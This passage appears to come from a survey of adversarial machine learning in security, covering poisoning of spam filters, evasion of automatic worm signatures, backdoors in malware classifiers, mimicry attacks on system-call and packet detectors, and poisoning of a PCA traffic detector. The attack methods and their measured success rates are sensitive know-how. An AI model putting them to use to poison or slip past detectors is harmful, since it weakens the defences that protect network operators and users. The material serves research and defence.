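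Other attacks rely on wrong labels, which the 2008 SpamBayes experiments excluded. Nelson and colleagues expected that an attacker who could get his mail labelled ham could put spam in the inbox. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack that gets spam delivered. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduces a filter's ability to detect spam.

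An attacker with access to the stored training data can poison a filter without writing any messages. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) tests this on a text message filter that learns from 979 examples and uses 48 words as features. The attacker deletes some examples and duplicates others to change the weight of a chosen word, such as "your" or "send". Every remaining message is genuine and has its original label, so checking messages one by one would not reveal the tampering. But the attacker has to break into the system that holds the data, which is harder than sending email, the only step the SpamBayes attack requires.

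Training data can also mislead a filter without an attacker. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a search for text resembling hidden instructions in the emails used to train a phishing detector based on the language model Gemma 2 9B. It concludes that the detector had learned to associate instructions and unusual formatting with legitimate mail. The search used the same fine-tuned model, so this is only weak evidence of what caused the detector's mistakes. SpamBayes users had a simpler version of the problem when they trained the filter on new spam and old ham, and it learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate.

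Tang and Li use the term "cross-dataset poisoning" for tests in which the training and test messages come from different collections. GPT-2 and BERT missed considerably more spam when trained on text messages and tested on email. This is a problem of unsuitable training data, and it provides little evidence of what an attacker could do by choosing the training examples.

Researchers still cite RONI as a defence, for instance in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025). *SAGE* cleans training data by comparing it with verified examples. Both methods need some data that the attacker has not influenced. If the attacker's emails are already in the inbox that RONI uses for its training and quiz sets, RONI will measure new messages against a filter that he has poisoned.

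## Worm and virus detectors that learned the wrong signature

The SpamBayes attacker sent real spam, and the filter learned the wrong patterns from it. Worm writers could exploit the same weakness to protect their worms. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network, usually through a flaw in server software. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that learned to recognise new worms from samples of their traffic, but the worm's writer controlled what those samples contained.

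### Automatic signatures

Around 2004, intrusion detectors blocked worms with signatures that specialists wrote by hand. Writing one took hours or longer, and Kim and Karp (2004) pointed out in *Autograph* that a worm might infect a large share of the vulnerable computers before the signature was ready. They cited simulations in which patching had to begin before the worm infected 5% of those computers to keep the final share below 50%.

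The Autograph system monitors the traffic entering a network. Worms often look for victims by trying addresses at random, so Autograph treats an outside computer as a scanner once it has failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses. Whatever that computer sends over successful connections goes into a pool of suspicious traffic. Autograph divides this traffic into blocks, counts how many connections contain each block, and turns the most common blocks into signatures.

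This works if all copies of the worm have a long block in common. A polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for every copy, so it may have no such block. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph* (2005), examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them still need some fixed bytes, such as protocol keywords or part of a memory address. These pieces, which they call tokens, are often too short to identify a worm individually. Their system, Polygraph, therefore combines several tokens in one signature, in one of three ways:

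- A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains every token on a list, in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to be in a particular order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches traffic whose total exceeds a threshold, much like the toy spam filter.

Polygraph needed only three samples of a worm that attacked the Apache web server to generate signatures that caught every new copy. Its three kinds of signature had false positive rates of 0.0024%, 0.0008% and 0.008%. A signature made from the longest single string that the samples shared would have blocked 92.5% of harmless requests, because that string was a standard part of web traffic.

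### The red herring attack

A conjunction signature requires every token that all the samples share, whether or not the worm needs it. In the red herring attack, the worm's author adds useless tokens to the worm and later leaves them out, so the signature no longer matches. Newsome, Karp and Song tested this attack on their own system in *Paragraph* (2006).

Suppose a worm needs token N to work and also carries two useless tokens, A and B.

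| Tokens in the samples so far | Signature | Tokens in the next copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, B | N and A and B | N, B | missed |
| N, A, B; N, B | N and B | N | missed |
| N, A, B; N, B; N | N | N | caught |

All of these samples are real worms with correct labels. The signature fails because the samples don't show which tokens the worm needs.

With 400 useless tokens, the signatures miss every new copy until the system has collected 400 samples. That many tokens fit easily in the web server attack that Newsome and colleagues used, because it already needed 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte tokens.

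To drop tokens at the right time, the author has to find out when a new signature is in use. A randomised version of the attack avoids this. Each copy includes each of α useless tokens with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the tokens have appeared in every sample by chance, so the signature requires them. The expected share of new copies that it misses is:

F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, the signature misses 70% of new copies after 100 samples and still misses 15% after 500. Tests with Polygraph's conjunction learner matched the formula.

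Newsome and colleagues also modelled an outbreak among 1 million vulnerable computers. The worm tries addresses at random, and the defenders monitor 1,000 addresses. Each time the worm tries one of these, they get a sample and instantly update the signature everywhere. If the signatures are useless until sample s, the share of vulnerable computers infected by then is about:

1 − e^(−s/1000)

In the model, an ordinary polymorphic worm infects 4,990 computers, or 0.5%, before the system has the five samples it is assumed to need. A worm that drops 400 tokens one by one infects 330,000, and the randomised version infects 305,000. A real outbreak could be worse, because distributing signatures takes time.

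This is a causative integrity attack. The attacker must know that the system requires every shared token, but does not need access to its other training data or control over labels. A later system, Hamsa, stops adding tokens to a signature once the signature matches little enough harmless traffic. In the case where Polygraph missed 70% of copies, Hamsa missed 5%.

### The correlated outlier attack

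Red herrings, which are useless tokens that a worm includes at first and later drops, do not work against Polygraph's Bayes signatures. Polygraph sets the threshold according to the scores of harmless traffic, so these tokens raise the worm's score without changing the threshold. A worm that drops them still scores high enough to be caught.

The correlated outlier attack instead uses tokens that appear together in a small share of legitimate requests. The attacker puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. Suppose ten such tokens all occur in the same 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm contains a random three. Each token is then in 30% of the worm samples and 5% of the legitimate requests, so in the Bayes signature it multiplies the odds of a worm by 0.30/0.05 = 6. If the token the worm needs occurs in one legitimate request in 10,000, it multiplies the odds by 10,000.

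| | Necessary token | Borrowed tokens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the worm | 10,000 | 6³ = 216 | 2.2 million |
| Legitimate request with all ten tokens | none | 6¹⁰ | 60 million |

The detector gives some legitimate requests a higher worm score than the worm itself. A threshold low enough to catch the worm therefore also blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and a threshold high enough to let those requests through misses every copy of the worm. Collecting more samples does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

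The defender's choice of threshold determines whether this is an integrity or an availability attack. Polygraph has a fixed limit on false positives, so it misses the worm if the affected share of legitimate traffic is above the limit and blocks that traffic if the share is below it. The worm's author cannot see the harmless traffic in the training data and has to guess which tokens occur together and how often. Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack tolerates large errors in these guesses. They also suggested a version for spam filters that uses words typical of job offers, which might make a user who understood the danger hesitate to mark the message as spam.

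### Noise injection

The red herring and correlated outlier attacks work even if every label is correct. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) studies a worm that also causes wrong labels. The worm sends one or two harmless decoys with each copy of itself, and the system stores both the copies and the decoys as suspicious traffic.

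Polygraph's designers had expected some harmless traffic in the suspicious pool. For conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, Polygraph sorts the pool into clusters of similar items and learns a signature for each cluster. Bayes signatures don't need clusters, and they worked until ordinary harmless traffic made up more than 80% of the pool.

The decoys interfere with both methods. Each decoy shares random strings with the copy it accompanies but lacks the tokens the worm needs. Polygraph favors clusters whose shared tokens are rare in harmless traffic, so it tends to pair each worm with its own decoy and learn the random strings the two share, which no other copy contains. The decoys also contain overlapping fragments of text that is fairly common in legitimate requests, such as the name of a browser. The Bayes signature scores each fragment separately, so a legitimate request containing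 the full text gets a very high total.

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They ran the attack 45 times with one pair of borrowed strings and 20 times with another. The table shows how often the attack kept the software from producing a useful signature. For Bayes signatures, they counted the attack as successful if the signature caught the worm but also blocked more than 1% of harmless traffic.

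| Signature | One decoy, first pair | One decoy, second pair | Two decoys, first pair | Two decoys, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 65% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 40% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 20% | 62.2% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that one decoy per worm, or 50% noise, is enough to defeat Polygraph most of the time. This is true of most of the signature types individually, but a defender who generated all three types would still have had a useful signature in more than half of the runs. With two decoys per worm, or 67% noise, the defender usually would not have had one, even though Polygraph had tolerated 80% noise when no attacker had designed it.

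The worm's author has to know how Polygraph learns and needs a sample of normal traffic to find suitable strings. He doesn't need to know how the system selects suspicious traffic, because the decoys come from the same computer as the worm and resemble it. One defence is to run suspicious input on a closely monitored server and learn only from input that takes control of it. Newsome and colleagues note that this would exclude decoys, but worms with red herrings would still be included because they are real worms.

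### The allergy attack

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker without a worm can use an automatic signature generator to block a service. Autograph, one such system, treats content that scanners send repeatedly as part of a worm. If the attacker's computers behave like scanners and then send parts of an ordinary request for a web page, Autograph can turn those parts into signatures. The network's own filter then blocks other people's requests for the page.

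Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph with requests for three university web pages, using two attacking computers. Autograph can keep a list of harmless blocks that it must not use as signatures, and they put the blocks from all three requests on it. The attack still worked because Autograph divided fragments of a request at different points than the whole request, producing blocks that were not on the list. In every test where the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least 8 of the 10 rounds produced a signature. Many of these signatures matched every request from the Internet Explorer browser, so they would have blocked far more than the chosen page.

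The test used recordings of only the attack traffic and the replies to it. In a real network, Autograph would also collect traffic from other scanners, which could make the attacker's blocks less prominent. Chung and Mok expected that the attacker could make up for this with more computers and more repetitions.

Like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, this is a causative availability attack. It is targeted if the attacker wants to block one page, although the resulting signatures may be much broader than he intended. He has to know how Autograph selects and divides traffic, but not its exact settings. He can learn what a normal request looks like by visiting the page.

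An attacker can get past a defence that checks each new signature against stored normal traffic by targeting requests that nobody has made yet. News sites, for example, often put the date in a page's address, so a signature containing next week's date matches nothing in today's traffic and passes the check. Chung and Mok (2007) later described two more advanced attacks that such a check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

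A 2006 paper attributed the wrong signatures to systems that learn without considering what the bytes do. Requiring evidence of a real break-in makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to send a working exploit. The attack is still possible if the attacker can add irrelevant content that ends up in the signature.

### Limits on any signature learner

Polygraph's conjunction learner is slow because it discards useless tokens one at a time. A better algorithm could be faster, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds, in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, on how long any algorithm that extracts patterns this way takes to find the right signature against an adversary.

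A simplified case shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose exactly one of 400 tokens is necessary, the system's verdicts are predictable, and the attacker can send both worms and harmless traffic. He sends an item containing half of the tokens that could still be the necessary one. If the system passes the item, in the worst case it contains the necessary token and is a worm. If the system blocks the item, in the worst case the necessary token is in the other half and the item is harmless. Either way the system makes a mistake, and about half of the candidate tokens remain. This can happen eight times before only one token is left, so no predictable algorithm can guarantee fewer than eight mistakes.

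An algorithm can also guarantee no more than eight mistakes in this case. It calls an item a worm if the item contains at least half of the remaining candidates, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. Eight mistakes are far better than 400 missed samples, so Newsome and colleagues suggested looking into Winnow, an existing algorithm with a proven limit on its mistakes.

### Email viruses and individual users

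In his 2008 thesis, Barreno studied a different problem, how to catch new email viruses that try to evade detection. Such evasion is an exploratory integrity attack. His detector combines global information about all users, which lets it generalise quickly, with local information about each user, which shows what is unusual for that person. A burst of attachments might be normal for a photographer but very strange for a colleague who rarely sends any.

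The detector uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method best known for finding topics in collections of documents. It learns patterns of email behaviour that many users share and describes each user as an individual mixture of them. Barreno tested it on traces from real viruses and reported that it caught many designed to evade detection. He concluded only that combining the two kinds of information "can be beneficial".

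### Poisoned malware collections and backdoors

Antivirus products still use signatures, some of which they extract automatically, but their classifiers learn from large collections of files, which an attacker may be able to add to. The labels in EMBER2024, for example, come from the antivirus products on VirusTotal, where the public can submit files. If an attacker's files end up in a training set labelled this way, the attacker has chosen their features but not their labels, as a worm writer does when adding red herrings.

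This could be enough to create a backdoor. If the attacker puts a hidden mark on benign programs, the antivirus products will correctly label them benign, and a classifier trained on these programs may also accept malware that carries the mark. The malware escapes by adding a feature that the detector associates with harmless files, whereas the worm in the red herring attack escapes by dropping a feature that the detector requires.

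The poisoning attack on Drebin by Suciu and colleagues also relied on correctly labelled benign apps, but it was meant to get only one specific app accepted. With a backdoor, the attacker can get any number of malicious programs accepted by putting the same mark on them. A backdoor is also hard to find by measuring accuracy, since ordinary test files do not carry the mark.

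## Intrusions disguised as normal behaviour

An intruder can evade a detector by making the attack look normal. Researchers have tried this kind of exploratory integrity attack on detectors that monitor the programs on one computer, detectors that inspect the contents of network packets, and classifiers that read only summaries of network connections.

### Windows of system calls

A program must ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and each such request is a system call. Stide, a detector developed by Forrest and colleagues in the 1990s, records the calls a program makes during normal use and stores every run of six consecutive calls, known as a window, in a database. When it later monitors the program, it counts the windows that are missing from the database. If a mail program suddenly opens a file, listens for network connections and starts a new process, several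 of its windows will probably be new.

A toy example shows the effect of the window's length. Suppose A, B, C and D are four system calls, and the program made two sequences in training, ABCD and CBA. An attack makes the calls ABA.

| Window length | Windows seen in training | Windows in the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB, BC, CD, CB, BA | AB, BA | normal |
| 3 | ABC, BCD, CBA | ABA | anomalous |

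With a window of two, the detector finds both halves of the attack in its database but cannot detect that they never occurred together. A longer window detects this but needs more training data, because otherwise more harmless sequences will be missing from the database and cause false positives.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, systematically exploited this blind spot to attack stide. They modified known attacks on two common Unix programs, passwd and traceroute, to reach the same ends through different system calls. In the modified attacks, the shortest sequence that never occurred in normal use was longer than stide's window, as ABA is for a window of two. The attacker has to know the window length and have a good idea of which sequences are normal. Barreno and colleagues describe follow-up work in which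 an attack imitated a less serious attack instead of normal behaviour. An analyst might not treat the resulting alarm as urgent.

A longer window does not help much if the attacker can add calls that do nothing. Suppose the toy program also made the calls BCBA in training, which adds BCB to the windows of length three. The attacker can now use the sequence ABCBA, because its windows ABC, BCB and CBA are all in the database. If he makes C and one of the Bs have no effect, the program has still done A, B and A in that order.

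### The mimicry attack on pH

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) used this kind of padding against pH, a detector related to stide that also slows suspicious programs down. If m of the windows in a program's last 128 calls are missing from the database, pH delays the next call by 2^m units of time. Twenty missing windows delay the call by about a million units, which in practice stops most attacks.

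They assumed that the attacker can take control of the program without alerting pH. This is often realistic, because many attacks take over a program by corrupting its memory, which involves no system calls. pH can detect only what the attacker makes the program do afterwards. They also assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and knows most or all of its database.

The attack then becomes a search problem. Let A be the set of all call sequences that pH accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A disguised attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

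A ∩ M ≠ ∅

If the harmful calls are M₁ to Mₙ, and N is the set of calls that the attacker can make harmless, then M contains every sequence of the form

N* M₁ N* M₂ N* … N* Mₙ N*

where N* means any number of calls from N, including none. N turned out to be very large. A program can try to open a file that does not exist, for example. The call fails and changes nothing, but pH records it like any other because it ignores whether calls succeed. Wagner and Soto found only a handful of calls that an attacker might not be able to neutralise, such as the one that ends the program.

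The search took less than a second because pH checks only six system calls at a time, so the last five calls determine which ones it will accept next. A program can treat each sequence of five calls as a node in a graph, draw an arrow for every permitted next call, and look for a path that includes the harmful calls in order.

They trained pH on a file server called wuftpd by downloading hundreds of large files over two days. They then chose an existing attack on the server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it. At first the search found no disguised version, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in the server's normal use, and padding cannot hide a call that is missing from the database. They therefore changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command prompt for the intruder. This needed eight harmful calls,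 and after a few hours with the search program they had a sequence of about 135 calls that contained them. Every window in the sequence was in the database, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the database with stide, which is stricter than pH, but never ran it as a live attack. They tested one attack on one server in one configuration. They used pH's actual database, so the result is for a white-box attacker, and they did not measure how well a real attacker could guess the database. They argued that machines with the same software and settings should have similar databases, so an attacker could study several and keep only the sequences they had in common. This list can safely be incomplete, because missing a normal sequence only leaves the attacker with one fewer way to disguise the attack.

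The server's training was also unusually narrow. A server in everyday use would presumably do more than send large files, giving the intruder more normal sequences to choose from.

Several of their suggested defences concern the features, since pH records the name of each call and little else. To pH, opening a shared library to read it looks the same as opening the password file to change it. A detector that also checked what each call acts on, and whether it succeeded, would make padding much harder. Barreno and colleagues argue more generally that a detector should use features of the intrusion itself, which they think would help against both mimicry and the red herring attack on worm signatures.

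### Blending into web traffic

Network anomaly detectors have less time for each item, so the fast ones rely on simple statistics. PAYL, a research detector from Columbia University, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length. It scores a new packet by how far its frequencies are from the average:

score = Σ |f_new(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

Here f_new(x) is the frequency of byte x in the new packet, f(x) is its average frequency in normal traffic, σ(x) is how much that frequency usually varies, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while attack code contains many non-printable bytes, so an ordinary attack gets a high score. Polymorphic worms also get high scores, because their copies differ from each other but none looks like a web request.

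Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), described a way round this. The attacker replaces each byte of his code with one that is common in normal traffic, adds a short decoder that reverses the replacement on the victim's machine, and fills up the packet with whatever bytes are still too rare. They also calculated how much filling he needs for a perfect match. Let f̂(x) be the frequency of byte x in the re-encoded attack before filling. Then

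final length = δ × original length, where δ = max f̂(x) / f(x)

Suppose normal traffic consists of 50% a, 25% b and 25% c, and the re-encoded attack is 12 bytes long, half a and half b. The letter b is twice as common as in normal traffic, so δ is 2 and the packet has to grow to 24 bytes. The attacker adds six a's and six c's, which gives 12 a's, 6 b's and 6 c's.

Fogla and colleagues assume an attacker who has already taken over a machine that regularly communicates with the target. He knows PAYL's algorithm but not its exact threshold, and he estimates the normal profile from the traffic he can observe. In the terms of *Wild Patterns*, this is a gray-box attack with surrogate data. They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their own department, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from a fifteenth day. He needed only 8 to 14 packets of a given length before his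 estimate of the single-byte profile stabilised, and 18 to 40 for a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

The first tests used CLET, an existing tool that pads attacks but does not replace bytes. PAYL could catch every CLET attack while flagging fewer than one normal packet in 10,000. The blended attacks got past much stricter thresholds, as long as the attacker spread the code over enough packets to leave room for padding. The table shows how many packets the attacker needed with the better of two replacement methods.

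| Normal packets flagged | 418-byte packets, single bytes | 418-byte packets, pairs | 1,460-byte packets, single bytes | 1,460-byte packets, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The attack succeeded even when the detector was set to flag a tenth of normal packets, a false alarm rate no network could tolerate. Counting byte pairs makes the attacker's job much harder in theory, since finding a one-byte replacement that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete. It helped surprisingly little, because the attacker can accept a few abnormal pairs. Normal packets also differ more from each other in their pairs than in their single bytes, so the defender has to set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets packets with a few abnormal pairs through.

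The result applies to detectors that rely on packet statistics. Fogla and colleagues note that detectors that look for executable code inside a packet might still find a blended attack, though this analysis takes longer per packet.

### Anagram's longer sequences and secret choices

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo at Columbia responded with a new detector, which they presented in *Anagram* (2006). It records which longer byte sequences occur in normal traffic, typically sequences of three to seven bytes according to Barreno and colleagues. There are far too many possible sequences to keep a count for each, so Anagram stores them in Bloom filters, which compactly record whether an item has occurred before.

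A detector can distinguish more inputs by counting longer sequences. "Listen" and "silent" contain the same six letters, so a detector that counts single letters cannot tell them apart, but the three-letter sequences in "listen" (lis, ist, ste, ten) are all different from those in "silent" (sil, ile, len, ent). Similarly, an attacker who matches the frequency of every byte in normal traffic may still produce thousands of sequences that never occur in it.

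The attacker could also try to match the longer sequences, or bury a short piece of attack code in a large amount of copied normal traffic. To counter this, Anagram's second defence picks several parts of each packet at random and tests them separately. The parts may overlap, and the choice is kept secret. If one part contains mostly attack code, the normal traffic elsewhere in the packet does not dilute it. The attacker therefore has to make every part that Anagram might pick look normal, as well as the whole packet.

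Fogla and colleagues proposed a similar use of secrecy for PAYL. Their detector would count pairs of bytes a certain distance apart instead of adjacent pairs, and would choose that distance at random before training. If several such detectors each used their own distance, an attacker would have to evade all of them without knowing any of the distances. The computing overhead rises in proportion to the number of detectors, and they had only preliminary results.

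Both defences are designed for an attacker who knows the algorithm, and they keep only a small random choice secret. This is sounder than hoping that nobody finds out which product a company uses. But the random choice affects the detector's output, and later research on Anagram showed that an attacker can discover it by sending queries and then use it to evade detection. The randomness therefore protects much better against an attacker who has to prepare offline than against one who can test the attack on the detector first.

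### Flow classifiers and valid traffic

Many newer intrusion detectors classify flows instead of reading the contents of packets. A flow is all the traffic of one connection, summarised in a row of values such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes, the protocol and the port. An attacker could in principle use the gradient methods described earlier to find a row that the classifier accepts, but he would still have to send packets that both produce this row and carry out his attack.

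In a hypothetical example, an attacker's flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, and he sees from the gradient that a smaller average packet would look less suspicious.

| | Original flow | Average edited on its own | 40 small packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Average packet size | 500 | 180 | 180 |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
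| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,500 |

The features in the second column may fool the classifier, but no real traffic can have them, because ten packets with an average of 180 bytes add up to 1,800 bytes, not 5,000. The third column is possible, but it also changes the number of packets, the total and the rate, and the classifier may flag any of these changes. The attacker could restore the original rate by stretching the flow to 3.6 seconds, unless the attack depends on speed.

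Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, list further restrictions. Some features, such as the protocol, are categories with no values in between. Others have a fixed meaning, and changing them at random may break the connection or violate a rule that a separate protocol check enforces. The attacker also controls only one side of the conversation, while many flow features depend on how the victim's machine replies.

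Researchers studying image classifiers usually require an attacker's changes to be small enough that people do not notice them. Nobody looks at most flow records, so it matters more whether real traffic could have produced the altered values. Around 2020, researchers began to build this condition into their attacks. FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea, changes one feature and then recalculates the ones that depend on it. Sheatsley and colleagues studied whether such constraints alone protect a classifier, and found that attacks could still succeed.

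A row can obey all these rules and still describe a combination of timing, sizes and replies that no working attack would produce. A success rate measured by editing the rows of a traffic dataset is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the same attacker could do on a network. To measure the success rate on a network, researchers have to generate the packets, check that the attack still works, and have the detector recompute the features.

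### Black-box attacks on flow classifiers

An intruder often gets less feedback than a spammer with a webmail account, because an intrusion detector may only send an alarm to an analyst and let the traffic through. If the detector also blocks traffic, the intruder can infer its decision from whether his connection stays open. Ennaji and colleagues also describe "silent probing", in which the attacker relies on indirect signs such as response times, packet delays and the system's use of resources. An outsider could plausibly use delays as evidence, but he would usually need some access to the defender's systems to observe their resource use.

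They consider black-box attacks more realistic than white-box ones against deployed detectors, but they also think each kind of black-box attack has practical problems on a network. Query attacks and searches along the decision boundary may need many attempts, and frequent probing can itself trigger an alarm. Transfer attacks need no probing, but they often fail because the surrogate's traffic differs from the target's.

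Several defences train the classifier on disguised attacks as well as ordinary ones. Ennaji and colleagues review one that uses a neural network to generate disguised traffic from the public dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The resulting detector resisted a query attack that estimates gradients from its scores, but its designers had tested it against only that attack. Another defence, by Debicha and colleagues, compares the outputs of two classifiers, one trained on clean data and one on disguised attacks. Its evaluation assumed a transfer attack with a surrogate similar to the target, so it is weaker evidence that the defence would resist an attacker who queries the detector itself.

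Their own defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning, is meant to mislead the attacker while he is still gathering information. Here the defender does the poisoning, by altering features of live traffic rather than training data. The system profiles the traffic and monitors it for sudden changes that might indicate probing. It then slightly distorts the features the attacker seems to be exploiting, so that he draws the wrong conclusions about the detector. They tested it against silent probing, transfer attacks and searches along the decision boundary, and report that it prevented evasion without making the detector less accurate.

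This resembles the false feedback that Barreno and colleagues suggested for spam filters. If the distortions vary between probes, an attacker may be able to average them out, as a spammer can with random errors in a filter's verdicts, but the extra probes give the defender more chances to notice him. If an attacker prepares everything on a surrogate and sends a single flow, there is no probing to detect, and the defence works only if the distortion happens to spoil his disguise.

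## Network anomaly detectors trained on the attacker's traffic

The intruders who imitated normal system calls and web traffic had to work with the detector's existing model of normal behavior. Many anomaly detectors retrain on recent traffic, so an attacker who can send traffic during training may be able to change that model before intruding. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tried this in *Antidote* on a detector for backbone networks, which carry an internet provider's traffic between cities. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in detail.

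The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic and wants the flood to cross the provider's network undetected. This goal makes the attack a causative integrity attack. It is also targeted, because he only needs the detector to miss floods along one route.

### How PCA splits traffic in two

The experiments used traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites and 15 links between them. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another is a flow, so there are 144 flows. (These are much larger than the flows in the previous section, which were single connections.) The detector doesn't see flows directly. It sees only how much traffic each link carries in every five-minute period. Suppose a flow enters at site D and leaves at site B by this path:

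D → C → B

Traffic that travels from D to C to B adds to the totals for both links and for the connections where it enters and leaves the network. The detector has 54 features, one for each direction of each link and one for each entry and exit.

A flood on one flow can be hard to spot on a link that carries many flows. But traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds these shared patterns. The first principal component is the direction in which the training data vary most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, in which the data vary most. On Abilene, four components accounted for most of the variation in all 54 features.

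The detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004, treats whatever these four components can describe as normal. The remainder is the residual:

residual = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c)

Here x is the list of 54 link volumes for one period, c is their average in training, V holds the four components as columns, and I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts the normal part, VVᵀ(x − c), from the total deviation, x − c. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

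Suppose a network has two links that always carry equal traffic, with 80 units on each at quiet times, 100 at average times and 120 at busy times. On a chart with link 1 on the horizontal axis and link 2 on the vertical axis, these points lie on a line that rises at 45 degrees. This line is the first component, and the length of a point's residual is its distance from the line. If a flood adds 40 units to link 2 at an average time, the point moves from (100, 100) to (100, 140), which is about 28 units from the line. A detector that allows distances of up to 20 raises an alarm.

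### Tilting the line

The attacker can prepare for the flood by adding traffic to link 2 while the detector is training, with more at busy times than at quiet ones.

| Time | Link 1 | Link 2 without added traffic | Link 2 with added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Busy | 120 | 120 | 160 |

The training points now lie on a steeper line, with a slope of 2. The same flood, at (100, 140), is only 9 units from this line, so the detector raises no alarm. The tilt alone would have reduced the distance from 28 to 18. The rest of the drop comes from the higher average on link 2, which moves the line up. To achieve this, the attacker had to increase the average traffic on link 2 by 20%.

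An attacker can easily skew PCA because it fits the directions in which traffic varies most, and he can create variation on the route he plans to use. In Nelson's threat model, he controls computers or a router at the site where the flood will enter. He can add traffic, but he cannot delay or remove other people's. He also doesn't falsify the traffic reports, because reports from neighbouring sites could expose him.

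Huang and colleagues contrast this attack with the one on SpamBayes. The spammer writes every word of his messages but supplies only a small share of the training examples. The network attacker can alter any or all of the training examples, since each one totals five minutes of traffic, including his, but he can change each only to a limited degree. Huang and colleagues therefore measure his effort by the volume of traffic he adds.

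### Three levels of information

All three attackers in the study know which kind of detector the provider uses. They differ in what they know about the traffic:

- The uninformed attacker sees no traffic. In each five-minute period he decides at random whether to add a fixed amount.
- The locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the one link where his own traffic enters the network. He might get it from a router he has taken over or from intercepted traffic reports.
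- The globally informed attacker sees the volume on every link, knows the route of every flow, and knows all future link volumes. He can also add traffic anywhere in the network.

The locally informed attacker follows a simple rule:

added traffic = (max{0, x − α})^θ

Here x is the current volume on the attacker's link, α is usually the average volume and θ controls the strength of the attack. The attacker adds no traffic when the volume is below average, and adds more as it rises further above average, as in the two-link example.

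Nobody could have the third attacker's information, but Nelson included him to find the most damage this type of attack could do. His best strategy, calculated approximately, was to add traffic only along the route he planned to flood, even though he could add it anywhere. His advantage over the locally informed attacker therefore comes from knowing more about the traffic.

For the main test, they trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute periods, poisoning one flow at a time. The left column shows the percentage increase in average traffic on the links along the poisoned flow.

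| Traffic added | Floods missed, locally informed | Floods missed, globally informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67% | 3.67% |
| 10% | 28% | 38% |
| About 18% | 50% | – |
| 30% | – | About 90% |

The uninformed attacker did worse than both. An earlier version of the study, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave a slightly lower figure for the locally informed attacker, 24% with 10% more traffic. Adding 4% more traffic doubled the detector's miss rate from 4% to 8%.

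Nelson thinks the locally informed attack is the most practical of the three, because an attacker could get the information and a 30% rise in traffic would probably attract attention. The defender cannot fix the problem by choosing a different threshold, since the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold when the locally informed attacker added 20% more traffic. Using more principal components did not help either.

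The floods were simulated, all the same size, and added to recorded traffic. The two weeks were the ones on which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest floods, so its initial miss rate of 3.67% is lower than usual.

### Poisoning over many weeks

A sudden rise in traffic may look suspicious, and the detector may flag some of it, so Nelson and his colleagues also tested a slow version called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding the periods it flagged as anomalous. The attacker adds a little traffic at first and more each week, so that each retraining makes the detector more tolerant of the next increase.

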